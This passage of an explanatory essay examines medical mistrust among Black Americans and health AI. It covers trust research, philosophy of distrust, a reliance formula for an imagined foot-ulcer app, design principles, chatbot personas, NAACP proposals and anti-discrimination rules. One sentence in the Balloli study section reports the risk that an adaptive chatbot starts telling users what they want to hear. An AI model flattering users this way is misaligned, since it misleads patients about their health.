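Mistrust may also explain only a small part of missed care. *Low use of routine medical care among African Americans* examined 3,191 people in the Jackson Heart Study who had a high risk of kidney disease. Only 7.0% of those who made little use of routine care reported low trust in their medical care, though this was higher than the 2.9% among the others. Those who made little use of care were also more likely to lack insurance (18.9% compared with 10.2%) and to have difficulty getting care (17.3%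 compared with 10.5%).

*Trust in the health care professional and health outcome* (Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues, 2017) combined 47 studies of patients' trust in the professionals who treated them. Trust correlated strongly with satisfaction (0.57) and weakly with healthy behavior such as taking medicines (0.14). A correlation of 0.14 means differences in trust account for about 2% of the differences in behavior. Trust had essentially no correlation with objective measures such as blood pressure and blood sugar (−0.02, 95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.03). But these studies took place in health care settings, so they provide little evidence about people who never see a doctor.

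More trust is not always better, either. *Trust in the healthcare system and mortality* (Lindström and Pirouzifard, 2022) followed 24,833 adults in southern Sweden for about eight years. People whose trust in health care was "rather high" and "not particularly high" died at about 0.8 and 0.6 times the rate, respectively, of those whose trust was "very high". The rates are adjusted for age, occupation, smoking, chronic disease and other differences. Too few people had no trust at all to give a clear result for that group.

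Lindström and Pirouzifard suggest that moderate trust is an advantage where patients wait a long time for cancer and heart treatment. Perhaps less trusting patients push harder to be seen. But serious illness may also bring people closer to their doctors and raise their trust, and adjusting for a yes-or-no question about chronic disease does not fully account for how sick someone is. The result is a reason to doubt that patients should trust as much as possible, but it is weak support for recommending mistrust.

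Mistrust does not always keep people away, as the prostate study by Malika's team showed. *The association of medical mistrust, clinical trial knowledge*, a survey in New York, found that in most groups more mistrustful people were less willing to join health research, but among Haitian participants and those of Southwest Asian or North African origin they were more willing. A health worker who helped collect the data suggested that people who know more about health may know more about both past abuses and current protections.

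The fall in Black men's doctor visits after the Tuskegee disclosure may still be the best evidence that mistrust can keep people from care. Mistrust probably harms some people severely. But many obstacles to care would remain even if everyone trusted medicine. *Conflict in intensive care units* (2026) notes that racial gaps in how many patients had recorded their wishes for future care did not narrow when researchers adjusted for mistrust.

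### Whose problem is it?

Even if mistrust did great harm, the mistrustful person would not necessarily be the one who should change. Jaiswal and Halkitis call the phrase "cultural barrier" "problematic and likely racist" because it makes mistrust sound like a trait of people of color. The phrase leaves them to overcome the mistrust, while the institutions that gave them reason for it need not change. Jaiswal and Halkitis compare this with HIV campaigns that told gay and bisexual men to wear a condom every time but ignored the social conditions that helped the virus spread.

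Benkert and colleagues describe mistrust as a protective response to discrimination and unequal access to housing, jobs and health care. Yet about three-quarters of the quantitative studies in their review did not describe such causes. A health official who reads a study that measures only patients' attitudes and behavior may conclude that the attitudes are the problem.

In *Is Trust Enough?* (2022), the philosopher Yolonda Wilson argues that asking "Why don't Black people trust vaccines?" is insulting because it implies that something is wrong with Black people rather than with their conditions. She also doubts that trust is the answer. If a hospital won Black patients' trust but kept undertreating their pain, the patients would be no better off and might complain less.

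Wilson also argues, as Data & Society's *Black Health and Data Expertise* summarizes it, that what looks like ignorance may be tacit knowledge, which people use to take care of themselves even if they can't always explain it. A patient who has had several rushed appointments may know to bring a relative and ask each question twice, which a doctor might take for suspicion. Nong and Platt found that knowing more about AI made no clear difference to trust, which also suggests that ignorance is a poor explanation for distrust.

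The critics are right about who bears responsibility, but a patient still has to decide what to do. Experience of clinics is good evidence about clinics, but weaker evidence about whether software can recognize an ulcer in a photograph.

Some writers think distrust can be both justified and harmful. In December 2020, the social welfare scholar Tina Sacks called many Black people's distrust "absolutely warranted", but she added in *How do we overcome mistrust in the vaccines, especially with Black Americans?* that Black people suffer more from going without lifesaving treatments than from harmful vaccines. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Bogart treats patients' mistrust as justifiable but still wants to reduce its effects.

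### When is distrust a fitting response?

Philosophers have tried to distinguish distrust from merely deciding not to rely on something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains that, for Annette Baier, trusting someone means relying on their goodwill. People also rely on chairs and weather forecasts, but that isn't trust in Baier's sense because these things have no goodwill.

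On Katherine Hawley's account, you distrust someone when you believe they have a commitment and do not rely on them to meet it. D'Cruz, in *Trust and Distrust* (2020), recounts her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, so you plan to eat the leftovers. If the colleague finishes her lunch one day, you may be hungry, but she hasn't betrayed you, because she never promised you anything.

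This account is useful for health tools, whose makers often specify what they do and do not promise. If a company sells an app for keeping a photo diary of one's feet, a user should not rely on it to find ulcers, but that is no reason to distrust the company. If the company suggests in its advertisements that the app finds ulcers but denies this in its terms of use, it is inviting her to rely on something it refuses to stand behind, and distrusting it is reasonable even if the app works.

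In a harder case from D'Cruz, your nephew, who has just qualified as a lawyer, asks to represent you in a difficult trial. You decline because you believe he is fully committed but too inexperienced. D'Cruz thinks this can still be distrust if the nephew ought to have known his limits. A start-up that sincerely wants to prevent amputations but has never tested its app on dark skin is in a similar position. Its good intentions do not excuse it from finding out whether the app works for the people it sells to.

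Another philosopher, Trudy Govier, lists grounds for distrust that include lying, breaking promises, manipulation, incompetence and lack of concern. The staff of the Tuskegee study lied to their patients and showed little concern for them, so the men would have been right to distrust the staff. A distrustful person also doesn't have to predict a particular misdeed. D'Cruz gives the example of someone who suspects a doctor of being generally inattentive or too easily influenced by drug companies. Similarly, the resident who suspected that a series of tests was done for money did not need to prove which test was unnecessary.

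It is less clear when distrust of a hospital should extend to an app. D'Cruz observes that doubts about competence can stay within one area, since a person who is bad at wiring may be good at plumbing. Doubts about goodwill spread more easily, because someone who doesn't care about you in one situation probably won't in another. But this reasoning applies to a single person or institution. A patient who distrusts a hospital has reason to extend that distrust to a separate company only if something connects the two, such as shared data, the same funder or the same lack of oversight. Otherwise, her distrust may be what the philosopher Karen Jones calls spillover, in which distrust spreads from its original target to others nearby.

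People who have often suffered abuse may not be able to wait for evidence about each new company before distrusting it. *Skepticism*, a philosophical defense of distrusting in advance, relates such distrust to a "burdened virtue", a trait that helps people survive oppression but harms them in other ways. Distrust can also have political value. D'Cruz describes Meena Krishnamurthy's argument that Martin Luther King Jr. was right to distrust white moderates, who he thought would not act justly on their own, and that his distrust helped guard against tyranny. A community that distrusts a health company might similarly press for tests that benefit everyone, including people who would have trusted the company without them.

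### When does relying on a tool pay?

A person can rely on a tool without trusting its maker, so the decision also depends on the odds and the stakes. Let p be the chance that the tool serves her well, G what she gains if it does, and L what she loses if it does not. If going without the tool would leave her no better or worse off, relying on it pays on average when

pG > (1 − p)L

or, equivalently, when p is greater than L/(G + L). If the loss is four times the gain, p must be above 0.8. If the gain and loss are equal, anything above 0.5 is enough.

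Bad experiences can lower p. Suppose that apps from careful companies serve 95% of users well and apps from careless companies serve 60% well, but a buyer cannot tell which companies are careful. A woman who has usually had good care might guess that a fifth of the companies are careless, which makes her p 0.88 (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6). A woman whose neighbors lost their legs after poor care might guess that half are careless, which makes her p 0.775. If L is four times G, the first woman should rely on the app and the second should not. Both have read the same leaflet and reasoned correctly from their experience, but at least one of them is wrong about how many companies are careless.

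Poor access to remedies raises L. If a patient can see a specialist the day after she discovers a mistake, L might be only twice G, and p has to be above 0.67 for her to rely on the app. If she has to wait two months, or nobody answers complaints, L might be eight times G, and p has to be above 0.89. With a p of 0.775, she should rely on the app in the first situation but not in the second. A poor patient can therefore have good reason to be more cautious than a rich one, even if they think equally well of the app.

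The calculation changes again if she has no other care, because going without the app is then harmful too. Let A be the value of her best alternative, which is negative if it leaves her worse off. Relying on the app is the better choice when p is greater than (L + A)/(G + L). The table shows the result when L is four times G.

| Her best alternative | Value (A) | p must be above |
|---|---|---|
| A good foot clinic | 0.5G | 0.9 |
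| Something that leaves her no better or worse off | 0 | 0.8 |
| Nobody checks her feet | −G | 0.6 |

So a woman with no clinic can sensibly use an app that a woman with a good clinic should refuse. This is one reason people use chatbots they doubt. But a shortage of clinics also makes the app's mistakes more harmful. If L is eight times G and A is −2G, p must be above 0.67 for using the app to make sense. Poor access to care can therefore make relying on a tool either more or less sensible.

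The woman with the foot app also does not have to treat all its results alike. Suppose she considers a missed ulcer 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip to the clinic. A clear result can then replace a visit only if it is right more than 99.0% of the time. In the earlier example, a clear result is right about 99.5% of the time if the app finds 91.5% of ulcers, as advertised, but only 97.7% of the time if the app finds 60%.

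She can distrust the app's reassurance and still act on its alerts. Even if the app finds only 60% of ulcers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy users, about a quarter of its alerts are real, and that chance of catching an ulcer is easily worth the trip.

These numbers are invented, and few patients could assign values to G or L. The formula also leaves out the insult of betrayal. Someone whose doctors lied to her may count a new deception as a loss even if her foot heals. She can use the formula to decide when to rely on a tool, but not how to feel about its maker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable to make themselves trust someone without any evidence that the person is trustworthy.

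### Justified, accurate and helpful

People arguing over whether distrust is "reasonable" often combine three questions that can have different answers: whether a person's evidence justifies the distrust, whether the distrust is accurate about the particular tool, and whether acting on it helps the person.

| What the person does | Justified? | Accurate? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses a COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020 because of how the government has treated Black patients | Largely | No | No |
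| Ignores a fingertip oxygen sensor's normal reading because of a false rumor about its maker, although it does read too high on her skin | No | Yes | Yes, if she seeks care |
| Stops using an app that misses 40% of ulcers on skin like hers, though nobody else checks her feet | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Doubts a well-tested app because a weaker one failed her, and sees a nurse who finds a different problem | Partly | No | Yes, by luck |

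The vaccine refusal shows why people can defend someone's distrust and still urge her to act against it. Her reasons also weakened over time, because by mid-2021 millions of people had taken the vaccines, including many Black doctors and their families. Her evidence justified distrust in December 2020 but might no longer have justified it by June, even though the history behind it had not changed.

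An immigrant without legal status who leaves Medicaid because she fears ICE faces a harder choice than any in the table. Her fear is justified, because health officials did share addresses. Whether leaving is a mistake depends on whether ICE already has her address, how likely it is to use it, and how sick she is.

The same questions apply to trust. Baseman and colleagues cite research on the "machine heuristic", the tendency to see machines as more objective and reliable than people. Some of the people Lee and Rich interviewed thought AI could not be unfair. Suppose someone who shares that view asks ChatGPT Health what to do about a severe asthma attack, because a doctor once dismissed her symptoms. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health usually underestimated such an attack. Her distrust of the doctor may be well founded, but a doctor's prejudice isn't evidence that a chatbot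 is accurate. Her trust in the chatbot would be unjustified and inaccurate, and she could die if she acted on it.

Unjustified trust gets less attention than mistrust, perhaps because it causes institutions less trouble. Institutions can see from uptake figures when patients refuse a tool, but a patient who believes a wrong answer looks to them like any other satisfied user.

### Is mistrust always rational?

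Baseman and colleagues call medical mistrust a "rational, protective response". This fairly describes how mistrust often arises, since people who have had bad care, or seen others get it, have reason to expect it again. But not every mistrustful belief is a rational, protective response.

Jaiswal and Halkitis describe beliefs that the US government helped create HIV to kill Black people, that HIV drugs are meant to kill the people who take them, and that companies are hiding a cure. They point out that a conspiracy theory is not false by definition, because some real conspiracies have come to light. At Tuskegee, government doctors deceived Black men for forty years. That history makes another deception easier to believe, but it is not evidence of a hidden cure.

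Some scholars whom Jaiswal and Halkitis cite interpret these beliefs as ways of explaining inequality or resisting medical authority. That may well be why the beliefs appeal to people, but someone who stops taking effective HIV drugs because of them will still become sick.

Jaiswal and Halkitis also say that parents who fear childhood vaccines are relying on faulty science. They are right to judge those fears by the evidence, and the same standard should apply to everyone. Black patients' mistrust will often be better supported than those parents' fears, because Black patients have more evidence of mistreatment. Calling all mistrust rational obscures that difference and doesn't help a patient decide which of her doubts to keep.

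### Distrust that confirms itself

Even distrust that begins with good evidence can stop responding to evidence. D'Cruz describes two ways this happens. People who are distrusted may become less trustworthy because they see no way to earn a better opinion, and a distrustful person tends to interpret even good behavior as a trick. Govier warns that extreme distrust can "corrode our sense of reality".

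If distrust leads few Black patients to share photographs with a company, it may build an app that works worse for them, which gives them more reason for distrust. A user's distrust may also stop depending on how well the app works, because she takes any result as confirming it. If the app reports no ulcer, she thinks its makers were careless, and if it reports one, she thinks they want to sell her a clinic visit.

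Mistaken distrust is hard to discover because people avoid what they distrust. Someone who refuses a good app never sees it work, whereas someone who wrongly trusts a company may find out when it sells her data. People may also take the harm from avoiding care as further proof that they were right to distrust it, as some residents did when they blamed a doctor for the deaths of two neighbors who had not seen one. Misplaced trust can also go uncorrected. For example, a woman with numb feet may not notice the ulcers an app has missed until one becomes infected.

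Much of D'Cruz's discussion of wrongful distrust concerns suspicion of Black people. He quotes the philosopher Laurence Thomas, who would look over his shoulder for whatever had frightened a white passerby and realize that he was the cause. A Black man in that position can do little to prove that he is harmless, and trying too hard may look suspicious. A hospital or technology company, by contrast, can publish its error rates and let outsiders check them. Patients' mistaken distrust therefore wrongs a hospital much less than strangers' distrust wronged Thomas, and its main danger is to the patients themselves.

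A patient can test her distrust by deciding in advance what would change her mind. She might say that she will use the foot app if a nurse she trusts checks its results against the nurse's own on 50 similar patients. If she can't think of any result that would satisfy her, her distrust may not depend on how well the app works. If she can, and the company refuses to provide it, she has more reason for distrust than before.

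### "A mindset"

Some of the sharpest criticism of mistrust comes from people who live with it. The resident who called it "a mindset" told Baseman and colleagues that many mistrustful people "are stuck in their own beliefs" that "the system is against you". The resident whose spouse had died after amputations worried that "being bitter and blaming others for everything" would get in the way of thinking differently.

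These views are awkward for critics of deficit framing. If researchers should take Black patients' knowledge seriously, they should also do so when the patients don't blame institutions. Critics might reply that the two residents may have absorbed a habit of blaming patients, but the one whose spouse had died still strongly mistrusted the health system. A person can hold an institution responsible for her mistrust and also decide that some forms of it are bad for her.

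Baseman and colleagues write that researchers who try to reduce mistrust might improve people's health but could also dismiss well-founded doubts. They also consider building wariness into technology on the community's behalf, but call this paternalistic because it takes the decision away from the people concerned.

Several residents also thought they had once trusted doctors too much. One had learned that "I had to be a part of it", and another said you should not "just believe everything they tell" you. Asking questions and doing their own research let them stay cautious without avoiding care, and gave them chances to find out when they were wrong. In *Stories From Black Women in Iowa About Reproductive Health Care Experiences* (2026), lack of trust was common, but the women did not always describe its effects as negative. Some changed providers or spoke up for themselves, while others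 did not go back for care.

Whether a person can leave a doctor she distrusts and still get care depends partly on where she lives and what insurance she has. A woman with three clinics nearby can switch doctors and still have her feet examined next week. If there is only one clinic, leaving her doctor may mean that nobody examines them.

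## How should tools and institutions respond to mistrust?

A clinic with no competitor nearby has considerable power over a patient who distrusts it. If the clinic wants her to use the foot app, it can try to raise her trust in the app, or it can try to make the app trustworthy and leave her free to refuse it.

A clinic might try to raise trust in an app that checks for ulcers by putting a Black nurse on the poster or asking a local pastor to recommend it. Neither step changes how many ulcers the app finds. For the app to deserve trust, the clinic would have to test it on patients like its own, publish the results and answer complaints. After seeing the results, some patients might sensibly use the app less.

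Suppose the app gives 100 results, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and the clinic tries two ways to improve the situation.

| | Right results patients follow | Wrong results patients follow | All results followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 60 | 6 | 66 |
| After an advertising campaign | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| After the app starts to flag doubtful results | 78 | 2 | 80 |

Compared with flagging, the campaign leads patients to follow three more right results and seven more wrong ones. A clinic that counted only how often patients followed the app would therefore choose the campaign, even though flagging is much better if a wrong result can lead to someone losing a foot.

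Patients also have to be able to refuse the app without losing care. They can't do that if the clinic stops examining the feet of those who decline it.

### Standing for, between or with a community

Baseman and colleagues describe three positions researchers can take toward a community that mistrusts medicine. In one, researchers "stand for" their own values, putting them first even if residents disagree. A team that believed in conventional medicine might design the foot app to steer users toward clinics and reduce their mistrust. This could introduce people to a useful technology, but the team might dismiss valid doubts about the app.

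Researchers can "stand between" the community and the institutions that have harmed it. They might teach doctors and officials about past abuses, or teach residents how AI works. Teaching residents gives them more work and implies that their ignorance is the problem. Researchers could instead build caution into the software, for example by blocking it from sending photographs to certain companies. This spares residents the work, but it is paternalistic.

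The idea that researchers should "stand with" a community comes from the scholar Kim TallBear. To do this, researchers must be ready to change their own aims. If residents said they needed faster appointments more than an app, they would have to consider dropping the app. Working this way takes time and is hard when residents disagree, as they did about whether patients or doctors were to blame for bad outcomes.

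Baseman and colleagues move among the three positions as circumstances change. They see a trade-off, because giving residents more say often gives them more work. Changing positions in this way is realistic, but a research team could also use it to justify almost anything it already wanted to do. It would help if researchers and residents agreed at the start on who makes the decision when the researchers want to release the app and the residents do not.

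### Seven principles for the foot app

Baseman and colleagues use the interviews to derive seven principles for designing health tools. The last column gives examples of how a foot app might follow them.

| Principle | What it means | Example in the foot app |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Say who made and funded the tool, why, and who benefits | The first screen names the owner and any clinic that pays for referrals |
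| Temporality | Help users get more out of short appointments | The app arranges a month of photographs so a nurse can quickly see any change |
| Information | Give timely facts, and explain what the user can control and what the doctor can | The app explains that she can keep weight off a sore but needs a clinician to prescribe antibiotics |
| Pluralism | Respect different views of health, including traditional medicine | The app asks about home remedies without scolding her |
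| Embodiment | Take seriously what users feel, even when tests find nothing | If her foot hurts, the app suggests an examination even when the photograph looks clear |
| Positivity | Keep routine tasks light and avoid adding to users' emotional burden | Daily reminders don't mention amputation |
| Agency | Help users question doctors and make their own decisions | She chooses who sees her photographs and can take them to another clinic |

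The principles draw on Black Feminist Thought, which treats Black women as experts on their own lives. The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who set out this body of ideas, describes power as working through laws and institutions, organizational routines, ideas that pass for common sense, and everyday dealings between people. The disclosure principle, for example, responds to the exclusion of Black people from institutions, while the temporality and information principles respond to clinics that rush patients and tell them little. Baseman and colleagues want designers to use the principles together.

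The researchers came to favor positivity late in their work. They had expected that teaching users about past medical abuse would help them make critical decisions, but residents named few historical events, and several said they tried not to dwell on bad things. The researchers concluded that people who already live with the effects of unequal care can reasonably avoid more distress.

Some of the principles can conflict. For example, a warning that the app often misses ulcers on dark skin is honest but not cheerful. The app could give the warning plainly and say where to get an examination. Embodiment is risky for people with numb feet, so the app should treat pain as a reason for an examination but never treat a lack of pain as reassurance.

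Nobody has yet tested whether a tool that follows these principles works better or earns more justified trust than one that doesn't. The researchers wrote the principles themselves and list revising them with residents as a future step. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, labels did little to protect buyers, which is a reason to test disclosure before relying on it.

### When a user prefers a home remedy

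Pluralism is hardest to apply when a user's preferred treatment conflicts with medical evidence. One resident believed that nearly everything people need to heal "can be found in the garden". Another resident's grandmother gathered medicine in the woods.

Suppose the app finds a probable ulcer, and the woman says she will treat it with leaves from her garden. The app would mislead her if it presented the leaves and a clinic visit as equally good options.

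But respecting her right to choose does not require agreeing with her about what works. *Where is this coming from?* (Balloli, Erickson and colleagues, 2026), a study of information about pregnancy, distinguishes topics with a clear medical consensus, such as vaccine safety, from those where guidance is limited or varies between cultures, such as some questions about diet. A tool might explain the same facts about vaccine safety differently to different people, while for those questions about diet it might reasonably offer more than one way to judge the advice.

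Doctors agree that a diabetic foot ulcer needs prompt treatment, so it belongs in the same category as vaccine safety. The app could ask the patient what she plans to put on the wound, say that it has no good evidence that the remedy works, and urge her to have a nurse look at the ulcer whether or not she uses the remedy. It could also list the signs of a spreading infection and leave the decision to her.

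The resident who praised the garden had a doctor much like this, who recommended medicines but, in the resident's words, "doesn't push it or force it". If a doctor or app scolds patients, they may hide their remedies, and the next nurse to treat a wound would not know what they had put on it.

With this approach, some people who would have gone to a clinic if the app had frightened them will stay home and may lose a foot. Designers have to decide whether that risk justifies more pressure. They should also hold ordinary medicine to the same standard of evidence, since the resident who went from ten pills a day to five may well have been taking some that did no good.

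### Questions a mother is afraid to ask

Balloli and colleagues held four online focus groups with 24 people who lived within 100 miles of a Michigan hospital. Eight were health workers, such as doulas, who support women through pregnancy and birth. Five were clinicians. The other eleven were pregnant or had given birth in the previous three years, and four of them had a background in health.

The groups discussed where people get information, how well hospitals' messaging systems work, and how misinformation had affected them. The researchers then showed them a picture of an imagined AI tool that matches questions to documents that clinicians have checked. If the tool finds no match, it declines to answer and offers to forward the question to the user's clinician.

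Most participants liked the idea, but they wanted to know who had checked the answers, when, and what would happen if an answer was wrong. One wondered what to do when the tool contradicted a doctor who was "still old school", since the doctor might be the one out of date.

One participant asked whether asking a question could get her flagged as "doing something problematic or illegal", and whether her doctor would then use it against her. Some participants feared being reported to child protective services. A mother who uses cannabis may not ask whether it gets into her breast milk if she thinks asking could lead to her baby being taken away.

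The offer to forward questions is a threat to her because the law requires doctors and nurses to report suspected child abuse. Balloli and colleagues recommend a plain-language privacy summary at first use, separate consent for each kind of sharing, and minimal data collection. Of these, minimal data collection would protect her most.

Their other designs address the questions about accuracy. Each answer would show its source, the reviewer's role and the date of the last review. Labels would mark topics where guidance often changes. Users could report a mistake and receive confirmation that someone had corrected it. They could also choose to read other mothers' experiences, provided the stories were as accurate as the medical documents.

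The health workers suggested building in a set of questions known as BRAIN, which stands for benefits, risks, alternatives, intuition and nothing (as in doing nothing). A woman whose doctor proposes inducing labor could use it to ask what would happen if she waited.

Balloli and colleagues also propose a "System or Service Card", a public document that states which questions the tool will not answer, who checks it, how to complain and what happens to the data. They argue that trustworthiness must be "inspectable and not asserted". But a mother caring for a crying newborn at night is unlikely to read the card, so it would protect her mainly if doulas, journalists or patient groups read it and told others when something was wrong.

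The participants judged a picture rather than a working tool, and all of them knew one state's health system. The overview of participants does not give their race, so it is unclear how many came from the groups with the most reason for mistrust. Google partly funded the study and employed one of the researchers. The team admits that keeping such a system accountable would take a lot of work, and that a chatbot that adapts to users' preferences may start telling them what they want to hear.

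### Does a Black persona change trust?

Some designers give a health chatbot a Black face, name or voice. Parker and colleagues summarize a study in which Harrington and Egede explored health chatbot design with Black older adults. A chatbot's apparent race, age and gender affected how credible it seemed, and participants found Black chatbots easier to relate to. But changing the chatbot's race did little to overcome their distrust of health care and its technology.

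Kim and colleagues worked with Black participants on a chatbot about COVID-19. The participants wanted it to be a "trustworthy voice" that could represent Black Americans to the medical system. A chatbot would do this if it collected patients' complaints and made a hospital answer them, but not if it only delivered the hospital's advice in a friendlier voice.

An experiment with human doctors also suggests that appearance alone has little effect. In a study published in 2019, Alsan, Garrick and Graziani randomly assigned Black men in Oakland, California, to Black or non-Black doctors. When the men had seen only a photograph of their doctor, both groups chose a similar number of preventive services, such as diabetes tests. After meeting the doctor, the men with Black doctors were much more likely to choose every service, especially the invasive ones, so something in the meeting mattered that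 the photograph did not convey. A chatbot's portrait is more like the photograph, although nobody knows whether talking with the chatbot could have some of the same effect as meeting the doctor.

ChatBlackGPT, which Black technologists released in June 2024, changes the content of answers. Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, compared it with ChatGPT on 271 questions about Black culture and travel. The two chatbots gave similar advice in a neutral or positive tone. The researchers read the answers to four questions closely and found that ChatBlackGPT gave more historical background, such as how historically Black colleges began.

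ChatBlackGPT's answers mostly required college-level reading, while ChatGPT's were typically at the level of grades 8 to 10. Such difficult reading would be a serious drawback in a health tool. Some users might also not want the history, since many of the residents preferred to stay positive. The comparison did not involve users or health questions, so it does not show whether anyone would trust ChatBlackGPT more.

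Tailoring is most useful when it fixes something that doesn't work. In earlier research that Baseman and colleagues cite, some older Black adults had to change how they spoke for a voice assistant to understand them. An assistant that understood their ordinary speech would serve them better, regardless of its persona.

A persona that raises trust without improving the answers could do harm. Researchers could test for this by having a Black character and a neutral one give the same mix of right and wrong answers. If people accept more of both the right and wrong answers from the Black character, the persona has made the tool more persuasive without helping people tell which answers are right.

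### Effects on health

Trust matters mainly because it may improve health, and the best trials of community-based care measure health directly. In 2018, Victor and colleagues reported a trial of 319 Black men with high blood pressure who were customers at 52 Los Angeles barbershops. In some shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist, who came to the shop and prescribed medicines. In the others, barbers encouraged healthier habits and doctor's appointments. After six months, the upper blood pressure reading had fallen by an average of 27 points in the first group and 9 in the second.

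Both groups heard from a barber they knew, so most of the extra benefit probably came from having treatment available in the shop. A trusted person's recommendation may help much less when the patient still has to find a clinic.

Community health workers, who often come from the same neighborhoods as their patients, can help patients spend less time in the hospital. Kangovi and colleagues tested such a program in 2018 with 592 low-income patients in Philadelphia, most of them Black. Over six months, patients who had a health worker spent less than half as many days in the hospital as the comparison group. But their ratings of their own physical health, the trial's main measure, improved no more than the comparison group's.

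Neither trial used AI. Ramjee and colleagues (2025) described one attempt to combine AI with community health workers, a chatbot in India called ASHABot. The workers asked it questions they were reluctant to ask their supervisors, and they came to treat it as an authority. The supervisors, who answered questions the chatbot couldn't, worried about the extra work. The study looked at how people used ASHABot and did not measure patients' health. One risk of this approach is that a patient who trusts her health worker may accept a chatbot's mistake when the worker repeats it.

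Few trials of community-designed AI tools appear to measure both trust and health. Balloli and colleagues mention a randomized pilot study of Rosie, a chatbot that answers new mothers' questions, but pilot studies are usually too small to show effects on health. The AI eye cameras at Johns Hopkins clinics got more Black patients checked, but the program was not designed to change their trust.

A trial of the foot app could compare the app alone, the app with a health worker, and ordinary care. Amputations are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference between the groups, so researchers could instead record how advanced each ulcer is when a clinician first sees it. They could also record whether patients followed the app's advice when it was right and doubted it when it was wrong.

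### What the NAACP proposes

In December 2025 the NAACP, the largest American civil rights organization, released a 75-page white paper that called for bias audits and "equity-first" standards for health AI, as reported in The Star's *NAACP pressing for ‘equity-first’ AI standards in medicine* (2025). The NAACP's *Building a Healthier Future* (2026), published in June, turns the white paper into proposals for governments.

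The NAACP wants developers to document which groups are in their data, which are missing, and how well their tools work for each. Under its proposals, AI that affects care under Medicare and Medicaid would undergo regular audits, with results available to patients. Patients could report an AI's mistakes to a national system, as people already can for medical devices. They would have a right to know when AI is used in their care and to opt out of "non-essential" uses.

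These proposals mostly aim to make AI trustworthy. They would do less for someone who downloads an app, because most concern AI in clinics and federal programs. For chatbots that people consult on their own, the NAACP asks only that federal agencies support guidance on responsible design.

In November 2026 the NAACP published another report, this one on access to health AI and the skills needed to use it. According to San Bernardino American News' *New NAACP Report Warns AI Could Deepen Health Disparities in Black Communities* (2026), nearly two-thirds of Black adults see racial bias as a major problem in health care, and a third expect AI to make it worse. About 3.8 million Black Americans live in homes without a broadband subscription. The report recommends better internet access, health education and training in AI skills.

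Broadband would remove an obstacle. Training may do less to build trust, since Nong and Platt found no clear link between knowing about AI and trusting health systems to use it.

The NAACP produced both the white paper and the November report with Sanofi, a drug company that sells insulin. Many residents of the two apartment buildings would find that partnership suspicious. Sanofi also describes itself as "AI-powered", so it has an interest in which rules governments adopt. The partnership doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several of them would impose duties on companies. The NAACP at least names Sanofi openly, so readers can take the company's interest into account.

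### Who decides, and who tests

Community involvement can mean anything from a single focus group to the power to stop a product. Digital Health Insights' *NAACP releases blueprint to tackle bias in healthcare AI* (2026) says the white paper calls for community veto power. The June proposals are milder, calling for patient advisory groups and for federal money to help community institutions shape how developers build AI.

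An advisory group can warn that the foot app works badly on dark skin, and the company can release it anyway. A veto would let the group block the app until the company fixed it. But somebody has to choose the group's members, and they may not agree with their neighbors. A veto could also keep the app from a woman who has no clinic and would rather have an imperfect tool than none.

A community could have a veto over only some decisions. Residents could decide together whether a company may collect photographs in their building, for example, while each person decided whether to use the finished app. Baseman and colleagues gave residents' leaders a similar veto when they dropped the Medical Mistrust Index at one building after a leader objected. Communities should be able to pay members for reviewing software, since it takes time that wealthier users never have to give.

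Whoever decides will need accurate figures for each group of users, and a company has a reason to make its own app look good. An outside tester could keep a set of test photographs hidden from the company, so that developers cannot adjust the app to fit them. The tester should agree in advance to publish the results, good or bad. The NAACP suggests federal pilot programs in rural clinics, tribal communities and other places that would measure community trust and the app's accuracy for each group.

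### American rules on discrimination

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination by race, sex, age, disability and other traits in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule on "patient care decision support tools" (section 92.210; Federal Register, 2024). The rule requires covered hospitals, clinics and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools could discriminate and to reduce the risk.

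The rule took full effect in May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* notes that changing priorities and a reorganization at HHS had left enforcement uncertain. A court later struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but not Section 92.210. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the remaining provisions were still in force.

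The rule should apply if a clinic uses the foot app to decide which patients to see first. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that it does not cover tools for billing or scheduling. That gap matters because a scheduling algorithm described in KFF's *The Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) made Black patients wait 33% longer than others. The rule also probably does not cover an app that a woman downloads and uses without a clinic.

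Another federal protection has become weaker. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars racial discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. Earlier HHS regulations applied this ban to disparate impact, which means unjustified harm to one group from a practice that seems neutral. HHS removed that standard in a 2026 final rule, according to KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026). The change matters for AI because most of its known biases are unintended, including that of the cost-prediction program that overlooked sick Black patients. It is unclear how much the change will weaken the separate duty in section 92.210.

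The Trump administration has also moved against state AI laws. KFF reports that a December 2025 executive order led to a Justice Department task force that challenges them. The order also directs officials to restrict broadband grants to states whose AI laws they consider "onerous". A state that requires strict bias audits could therefore lose funding for internet access, which the NAACP says many Black households lack.

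State law on AI is unsettled in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI law would have required health care providers and insurers to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026 the state replaced it with one that takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the new law as focusing on the outcomes of AI systems rather than the technology. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law.

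Colorado's attorney general has said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. A company that never checked its app on dark skin might not fit that description, even though its users could be harmed just as badly. Consumer groups, including the privacy organization EPIC, have asked the state for stronger rules.

### Cost and innovation

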